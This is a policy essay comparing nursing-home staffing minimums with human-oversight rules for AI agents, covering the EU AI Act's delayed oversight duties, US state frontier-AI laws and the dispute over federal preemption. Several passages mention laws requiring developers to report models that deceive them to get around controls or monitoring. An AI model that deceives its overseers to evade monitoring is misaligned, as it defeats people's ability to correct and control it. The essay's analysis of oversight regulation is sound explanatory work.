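In *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy* (2025), a federal court in Texas ruled that the agency had exceeded its power. The government argued that Congress had required a registered nurse for "at least" eight hours a day, which left room to require more, and had given the agency broad authority over residents' health and safety. The court held that homes may exceed eight hours, but the agency may not raise Congress's minimum to 24. It also struck down the minimum nursing hours per resident, because Congress had tied staffing to residents' needs and the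 rule applied the same numbers to every home.

An Iowa court struck down the same requirements in June 2025. In July, Congress barred the agency from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. The agency then repealed them, effective February 2, 2026.

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care* (2025) estimates that the repeal saves about $5.5 billion a year. It cites a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses and warns that rural and tribal homes might have closed under the standards. Werner (2026), in a public comment of the same title opposing the repeal, projects that the standards would have saved about 13,000 lives a year.

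The two figures imply a cost of about $424,000 per life saved, far less than American regulators usually accept. But nursing home residents have fewer years left than most people, and the projection depends on how much an extra hour of care helps, which is disputed in the studies of state minimums.

Werner and colleagues also tested the warning about closures, in research that Penn LDI describes. They followed nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023 and found that state minimums raised staffing without causing closures. Homes spent about $273,000 more a year on labour, but their net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000. Werner calls the reasons for this rise a bit of a mystery. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out in *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures* that the research did not check whether homes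 had cut housekeeping, activities or beds for Medicaid residents.

The research is good evidence against the claim that any minimum will close homes, but the federal rule would have been much more demanding. Werner notes in a comment that two thirds of homes were below the rule's minimums in every month of 2023. Werner thinks this shows why the rule was necessary, though an opponent could cite the same figure as proof that it was unrealistic.

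The shortage of nurses is only part of the staffing problem, because aides would have supplied about 70% of the required hours. Aides' median income is about $30,600 a year, and Penn LDI reports that their turnover approaches 100%. Higher pay would attract more aides, but if a minimum comes without higher Medicaid rates, each home has to fund the raises itself.

The federal government has since chosen to subsidise recruitment. In October 2026, CMS and the states announced a $275 million programme that offers nurses up to $40,000 in student loan repayment (CMS, 2026). The programme may ease the shortage, but it sets no minimum for any home. According to OPEN MINDS's *18 States Urge CMS To Reinstate Targeted Nursing Home Staffing Mandate*, 18 state attorneys general want new minimums only for certain for-profit homes. Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to restore minimum staffing more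 widely. Their *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026) links the repeal to political donations by nursing home executives, though Congress and two courts had blocked the rule before the repeal.

### Counting reviewers or testing them

A law could set a similar minimum for AI oversight, such as ten minutes of human review for every hour an agent works. Companies would have the same reasons to hire the cheapest people who count as reviewers and to spend less on everyone else, including the engineers who keep the agent's logs readable. The law could require people with relevant expertise to do some of the review, and the results for licensed nurses suggest that this would help.

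A minimum standard for AI oversight would also have to specify the period over which companies measure staffing. *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care* explains that average staffing hides differences between days. A home can average 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day over a week with 4.0 on weekdays and less than 2.2 at weekends. An AI agent can work all night, when few reviewers may be on duty, and a daily average could hide that gap.

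Hours worked are probably a worse measure of oversight than of nursing. An aide who spends an hour with residents has usually washed or fed somebody, but a reviewer can spend an hour approving nearly every prompt without reading it.

Measuring results avoids this problem but creates others. A nursing home can improve its health figures by admitting healthier people, and an AI company can improve its safety record by taking easier work. Serious accidents may also be too rare to show which companies are careful. Suppose a careful company averages one a year and a careless company averages two. By chance alone, the careless company will have none in about one year out of seven, and the careful company will have two or more in about one year out of four.

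Testing reviewers with planted errors gives an answer much sooner. If the pass mark is 35 out of 50 errors caught, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will pass about 97% of the time, and one who catches half will pass less than 1% of the time. The tests would have to be unannounced and resemble real work, or companies would assign their best reviewers to them.

Companies can also treat a minimum standard as a target. If the minimum is 75%, a company whose reviewers catch 90% of errors could save money by letting that rate fall to 75%. The decline would be easiest to notice at companies that keep their legal duties and voluntary policies in separate documents. A graded standard could discourage it by rewarding each improvement above the minimum.

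Regulators have used both payments and public ratings to encourage better staffing in nursing homes. Illinois pays homes more through Medicaid if they have more staff, and *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (Olenski, Shen et al., 2026) associates the policy with a modest improvement in some aspects of residents' health. The federal government publishes star ratings, and in 2018 it announced that it would downgrade homes that lacked a registered nurse for the required eight hours, according to *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards*. An AI regulator could similarly publish detection scores, or inspect high-scoring companies less often.

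The minimum can also vary with the risk. *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* (Bowblis, 2022) examines a benchmark that rises with residents' needs and finds that the vast majority of homes did not meet it. An equivalent standard for AI agents would require more review of an agent that can move money than of one that drafts letters. It would also need regular revision, because a software update can suddenly give a letter-drafting agent the ability to move money.

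## The European Union's duty of human oversight and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act sets a binding minimum standard for human oversight, but the standard contains almost no numbers, unlike the American staffing rule for nursing homes. Companies that sell certain AI systems must make it possible for people to oversee those systems, and organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to do so.

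For uses such as hiring and lending, these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved the date to December 2, 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act calls the company that puts a finished AI system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the software firm is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

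The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the provider's duty in full. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
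- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely.

The provider can build these measures into the system, tell the deployer which ones to carry out, or do both. An explanatory passage of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that where appropriate, the system should have operating limits it cannot override.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A seller could replace approval prompts with an automated check, as sellers of coding agents have done, as long as a person could still follow the system and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

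The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act binds both providers and deployers, so it avoids much of the danger of binding deployers alone. But it doesn't specify how many systems one person may oversee or how many errors that person must catch. An employer could assign one trained recruiter to a tool that ranks 2,000 applicants a day, leaving the recruiter about 14 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour shift. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee the tool "effectively" at that speed, but it would have to win that argument case by case.

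### Which AI agents are covered

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that must already undergo an outside safety assessment, or if its purpose is on a list in the Act. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes choosing job applicants, grading students, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, and several uses in policing, border control and the courts. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision.

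Most of the agents discussed so far are not on the list. It normally excludes a coding agent that deletes a customer's database and an agent that pays invoices. It covers credit scoring but not financial fraud detection. It also omits agents that developers use for their own AI research, although the models of AI races suggest that overseeing these agents could matter a great deal.

The Act was not written with agents in mind, and in September 2025 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it would regulate them, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*. The Commission now answers that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, which are not a separate category. According to Arthur Cox, its draft guidelines of May 2026 assess a group of cooperating agents as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the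 duty by dividing a hiring decision among several agents. If a seller markets an agent for almost any purpose, the draft also treats high-risk uses as intended unless the seller consistently excludes them.

Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the European market. It also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act would therefore still cover the bank in the earlier example, which ran its agents through an office abroad, if the agents scored European borrowers.

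Large companies that break the oversight rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat bigger firms, reducing the maximum fine for one with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

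Except in biometrics, the provider of a listed system assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to test the stop button before the product goes on sale. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on inspections and complaints after that.

### Why the date moved

The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities, which it says threatened to raise compliance costs significantly.

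The standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so without one it has to guess what a regulator will accept.

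The lack of a European standard is a better reason for delaying Article 14 than Article 26. A provider that guesses wrong about the standard may have to redesign its product, but an employer doesn't need a standard to train a recruiter, authorize them to overrule the software, and keep the logs. The amendment postponed both duties together. Some deployers did need the time. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed missing records of human oversight among the gaps small companies still had before the old deadline.

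The evidence on cost is weaker. The Korean news article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimated cost of €29,300 per system a year and argues that the Act will still burden European companies trying to catch up with American ones. At that rate, a 16-month delay saves about €39,000 per system. The saving would matter to a start-up with several products, but it seems unlikely to determine which continent leads in AI.

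Banks, which use AI to score credit, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only buy Brussels time. If Raposo is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027.

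The argument against the delay is that it leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection of mandatory human oversight for another 16 months. Nobody has measured how much harm that will do. Some existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to these decisions, so people keep some protection in the meantime.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). The duties will now start even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another amendment, which may be easier the second time.

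### The wording stayed the same, but fewer systems are covered

The Digital Omnibus changed several provisions that determine when Articles 14 and 26 apply, but it left the text of both articles unchanged.

The most important exemption covers high-risk systems that go on sale before the duties start. They are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start gives companies longer to qualify for it. The amendment also clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. If a company launches a hiring agent in November 2027, it could therefore still sell the same design in 2031 without the controls Article 14 requires, and private employers using it would be exempt from Article 26 as well.

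Sellers update AI agents so often that many agents may soon lose this exemption. But it also gives sellers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including those that would make an agent easier to oversee.

The amendment also changes the rules for AI in products. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger somebody. It lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It also removes machinery from the Act's main rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, including requirements for human oversight, but the list of provisions it has to reproduce omits Article 26. Factories that use such machines may therefore have no specific duty to assign a competent overseer, though general workplace safety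 law still applies.

The amendment also weakened a duty already in force, which required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now need only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for trained overseers has not yet taken effect and will apply only to high-risk systems.

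Legislators kept or tightened some rules. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems that they themselves judge not to be high-risk, but according to Freshfields, negotiators dropped the proposal. Legislators also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. They added fines for suppliers that do not give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs, which should make it harder for a model maker to leave all the safety work to its customers.

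### Is this a race between governments?

Governments were certainly talking about a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a belief among policymakers that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri reports that President Trump pressed allies to loosen their rules and that Vice President Vance warned Europeans against regulation that might slow Western AI. Raposo writes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the Digital Omnibus.

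This is evidence of pressure, but it does not show that the pressure caused the delay. The amendment never mentions the United States or China. Competitiveness appears in its reasons for reducing overlap with product safety laws, but not in its reasons for the new dates. Officials would have had reason to leave an embarrassing motive out of a legal text. But the standards would have been just as late if the US government had said nothing, and their lateness alone could have led to a postponement.

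The threat of companies relocating, which usually drives a regulatory race, is also weak here, because a provider that left Europe would still have to comply with the Act to sell there. The delay helps American companies selling in Europe as much as their European rivals. European start-ups may still be at a disadvantage, because an American company can first grow in a home market without these rules. European governments might therefore worry about local firms falling behind even if none would move away.

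Abiri doubts that weaker rules would help much with that. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by cutting safeguards may not last. This is a good point, but Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation is less convincing. It includes a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that regulators had admitted to supervised trials, and 80% growth in European AI investment. Supervised trials differ greatly from a general duty of oversight, and the high-risk duties had not started when investment grew, so the growth is not evidence that investors are comfortable with them.

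The United Kingdom, by contrast, loosened a related rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its earlier law generally prohibited companies from letting software alone make decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, unless the person had consented or another exception applied. The new law allows most such decisions if they do not rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell the people affected and let them challenge the result and ask for human intervention. In many cases, companies therefore need a person to review a decision only after someone complains.

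The British government introduced that bill in October 2024, more than a year before the Commission proposed its delay, so it could not have been responding to the delay. The bill may have influenced the Commission, which proposed a separate data package in November 2025 that would also make automated decisions easier to justify. But the British government and the Commission had both been hearing complaints about the same European privacy law, which Britain had inherited, and those complaints could explain the similarity. Freshfields expects an agreement on the data package in the first half of 2027.

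South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, has required companies since January 22, 2026 to provide human supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The government said it would impose no fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government may be cautious because it fears burdening Korean companies, or because any new system of regulation is difficult to start.

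In about two years, one government loosened a rule, the European Union postponed one and another government introduced one. The European delay resembles Vogel and Kagan's political drag more than a race to the bottom, because concern about competitors may have made the rule easier to postpone, but the EU still intends to enforce it.

The Digital Omnibus also makes one kind of race to the bottom within Europe less likely. If each country supervised the companies based there, a company could base itself in a lenient country. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an agent that OpenAI or Google builds on its own model, wherever in Europe the company has its office. National authorities still supervise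 some fields, such as critical infrastructure and border control, and most companies that build on somebody else's model.

### Has the European rule spread?

The European Commission says in its summary, *AI Act*, that the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". There is little evidence so far that the oversight duty has changed companies' practices worldwide, which is unsurprising because no company has yet had to comply with it. Some may have prepared for August 2026 and kept the controls they built. Judging by Bradford's conditions, stop buttons and readable logs are more likely to spread than the assignment of trained staff.

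The delay postpones any such effect by at least 16 months, a long time in a market where sellers changed the main safeguard on coding agents within one spring and summer. Sellers are now deciding how their agents show their work and when people can interrupt them. If those designs become standard before December 2027, changing them will cost more, and sellers will have a stronger reason to make a separate European version.

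The rule can also spread when other countries copy it. South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act a few months after the European Act took effect, and the Korean list of high-impact uses overlaps with Europe's list of high-risk uses. European influence is therefore plausible, although Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years. The postponement came too late to affect their vote, but legislators elsewhere can now cite it as a reason to wait. A company that sells a hiring agent in both Seoul and Paris already has a legal duty of human oversight in South Korea, but the similar European duty has not yet taken effect.

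## State laws on frontier AI and the dispute over federal preemption

The United States has no federal law like the European AI Act, so the binding rules for American frontier developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating them. Since 2025 Congress has argued over whether to replace these laws with a national rule, and whether states could then go beyond it.

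### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. According to the policy site PolicyRisk, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and treats a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to the California Legislature's text, it must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, mainly publishing a short report on each new model and reporting serious incidents.

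New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use largely the same definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
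| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

These laws mostly require published plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. None of them requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions. A California State Assembly analysis notes that SB 53 only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards. A company whose framework relied entirely on automated monitoring could therefore comply, as long as it described the monitoring accurately and carried it out.

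SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack could cause deaths or damage on the scale described above. A coding agent that deletes one customer's database falls far below that scale.

The reporting duty is more useful for oversight because developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. Officials can then learn that oversight failed even if nobody was hurt.

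The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the maximum fine for breaking the European oversight rules is at least 3%. A developer that ignored its own framework would probably lose more from the bad publicity than from the fine.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and that version was much tougher. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

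New York's governor can ask legislators for amendments before signing a bill, a power that MultiState (2025) calls unique. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring its text close to California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York still went further than California in a few ways, such as the 72-hour deadline and the ownership filings.

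*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois started from the same model and added the first state requirement for annual independent audits of large developers. Audits address a weakness in California's law, which requires the state to discover for itself that a company has stopped following its framework. As with the White House Accord, however, auditors can hold a company only to the promises it has made.

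California's law therefore led New York to weaken its bill and gave Illinois something to build on. This is more like the copying that Magnuson found in company law than a race.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in 2024, covered decisions such as hiring and lending. It was closer to the European rules because anyone denied a job or loan with the help of AI could appeal and, where technically feasible, have a person review the decision. Legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to guard against discrimination but keeps a qualified right to human review. As under Britain's revised rule, a company might not have to have a person look at a decision until somebody complains.

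### How a national minimum becomes a maximum

A federal minimum standard can also become the most that states may require, as happened with medical devices. In 1970, California began requiring approval of new devices, which federal law did not yet require. In 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women, Congress required manufacturers of the riskiest new devices to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The same law barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones unless the FDA granted an exemption.

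Twenty years later, a doctor treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres, above the limit of 8 on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing that the catheter's design and labelling were defective.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. It reasoned in two steps:

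1. The FDA had approved this particular catheter, and Medtronic could not change the design or label in ways that affected safety without permission. The approval therefore imposed federal requirements on the device.
2. A jury that found the design negligent would in effect be requiring a safer one. That was a state requirement in addition to the federal one, even though no state legislature had written it, so the 1976 law displaced it.

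Patients can still sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's rules, but if the manufacturer has complied, they generally cannot argue that it should have done more. The clause that Congress had passed 32 years earlier did not mention lawsuits, but under it the federal standard had become the most that state law could require.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, defended this result by arguing that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it saved. A jury may therefore demand a design that does more harm than good, whereas the FDA considers both groups of patients. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and was unlikely to have taken away their right to compensation without saying so.

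In 1996 the Court had allowed similar lawsuits over a device that reached the market by a quicker route. On that route, the FDA mainly checked that a device resembled an older one. This review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The ceiling therefore applied only where the regulator had examined the product closely. A comparable rule for AI would be easier to defend if federal evaluators had tested a model in depth than if the developer had only published a plan.

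Even a thorough review can miss a fault. In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss lawsuits over a heart-defibrillator wire that Medtronic had stopped selling because it could fracture. A bill introduced that year to let patients sue in such cases did not pass. The Fair Labor Standards Act, by contrast, lets states respond to new problems without waiting for Congress.

### From a moratorium to a narrower override

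The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws began in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a large budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked laws that restricted or regulated AI models and automated decisions, but allowed laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators considered shortening it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise power over AI remains.

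Pressure for preemption returned in November 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and President Trump promoted the idea online, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress dropped it from the bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and thought a compromise might leave states some areas to regulate.

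On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. In it he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and asked for a bill setting one national policy. The President cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the lawsuits and the threat to withhold money could only pressure states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a little over a week later.

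In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious compromise, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and audits nationwide. In return, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people sell and use AI. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking.

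The sponsors and their critics disagreed about whether the draft raised or lowered the standard. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, described the draft as raising the leading state laws to national standards. That was true for states with no frontier AI law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

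The reporting rules illustrate Steinhauser's concern. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The draft would therefore have displaced the state laws that require companies to report such deception, without replacing that requirement.

The sponsors restored the reporting of deception when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill left states more room, as it would override only their rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. But those three subjects make up most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws cover, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three laws as targets. The override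 also no longer had an end date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that it would restrict the states permanently.

The July bill also applied its full requirements to fewer companies than the state laws. All three states would require a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI development spending over three years to publish and follow a safety framework. The July bill imposed that duty only on companies that had spent at least $1 billion, so this developer would have been exempt, and no state could have imposed the duty instead.

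### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff had proposed a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and on December 2 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force.

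| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | No binding federal standards | The federal government, through licensing | The federal government |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who may block a model | The federal government, if the model is dangerous | The federal government, which must approve each release | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
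| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act is the most important of the three for human oversight. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The center could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, which is the kind of limit that did best in Gan's model. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, giving them a reason to keep oversight even where no rule required it.

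But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The draft would also leave the level of oversight to the regulator, who could set it low.

Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Legislators would still have to word the law carefully to protect stricter state rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the federal car-safety law contained a clause preserving lawsuits. The federal regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Court found that the suit would have interfered with that decision.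 If the MONITOR Act became law, a developer with federal approval for a model could similarly argue that a state ban interfered with the federal decision. A clause that expressly let states block federally approved models would make that argument much harder.

None of these bills is close to passing, and any that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Overriding state laws was also what Obernolte wanted from the original compromise. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Any larger group of Republicans may again ask for preemption in exchange for their votes.

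### One national rule or a floor

Supporters of a single federal rule worry first about the cost of complying with many different state laws. If a developer earns $500 million a year and each separate set of rules costs it $500,000 a year in lawyers, reports and record-keeping, three sets would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of its revenue. Fifty sets would cost $25 million, or 5%.

These costs multiply only if differences between the rules force a company to repeat work. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it still needs to report within 24 hours if lives are in danger. When rules overlap like this, a company can mostly follow the strictest one. Contradictory rules would be much worse. If one state required a developer to keep all logs for five years and another required it to delete some after one year, no single policy would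 satisfy both.

The objection that regulation burdens small firms is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary employers and lenders, than against these laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

State laws also raise a democratic objection. A developer will probably not train a separate model for each state, so a strict California rule on training could determine what people in Ohio can use, although they have no vote in California. Other states can expect limited help from the courts. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Other states are therefore more likely to seek relief from Congress.

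The federal government is also better placed to do some of the oversight. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, may require secret information that state officials do not have. This is a reason for federal testing, but a state could still impose stricter rules on a model that had passed.

The first argument for a floor is that it lets states experiment. State laws included frontier safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits before Congress had agreed on anything, and the June draft closely followed those laws. If the Senate had accepted the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, states could not have enforced any of these three laws, and members of Congress would have had much less to draw on.

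A floor also lets states make up for a federal rule that starts weak or becomes outdated, as many did by setting minimum wages above the federal one. AI changes faster than prices do, so failing to update an AI rule would do damage sooner than failing to update the minimum wage. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for a strong federal floor and warning against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

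Congress has options between these positions. It could make an override expire after three years unless renewed by another vote, as the June draft would have done. Three years is a long time in AI, but much better than a permanent override. Congress could also follow its approach to car emissions, which would leave developers with at most two sets of rules. Bullock argues that the division of power over AI is too complex to settle "in a single stroke", which is a reason to decide these questions subject by subject.

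For frontier developers, the case for a floor is stronger at the moment because only three states have frontier AI laws, the rules are similar, and the companies with the heaviest duties can afford them. That case could weaken if states gave conflicting instructions on how to train a model.

### Do weak laws prevent strong ones?

Some supporters of strict regulation oppose mild laws because legislators may pass one and consider the problem solved. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could forestall stronger regulation just when Congress seemed ready to act. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates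 reacted angrily and Anthropic then said it would revise the draft.

Others expect a mild law to make a stricter one easier to pass. MultiState describes SB 53 as a small step that legislators can build on. Officials who receive incident reports can learn which safeguards fail, and companies that already pay for audits may want their rivals to pay too.

Events since 2024 mostly fit this more hopeful view. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Illinois then added an audit requirement. Demand for regulation evidently continued after the three state laws, since by December 2026 members of Congress were proposing powers to block models.

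They may not have done much to create it either. The September letter to the Senate cites a summer of incidents involving AI agents and whistleblower accounts, which could have led to the stronger bills even if no state had acted. On the other side, New York might have kept its ban on risky releases if California had not offered a milder text to copy, and a Virginia bill to license private auditors of AI was reduced in 2026 to an instruction to study the idea.

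Older laws suggest that weak federal standards can be strengthened, but slowly. Congress left many of the worst-paid jobs out of the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938 and did not add them until 1966, though states could protect those workers in the meantime. Patients injured by approved medical devices had no such alternative, because state courts could not grant them the remedies Congress had refused.

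A weak law is much more dangerous when it prevents other governments from passing a better one. If California's law proves inadequate, California can strengthen it and New York can pass a stricter one. Only Congress could correct a weak federal law that permanently overrode state laws, and the companies it protected would have good reason to lobby against any change.
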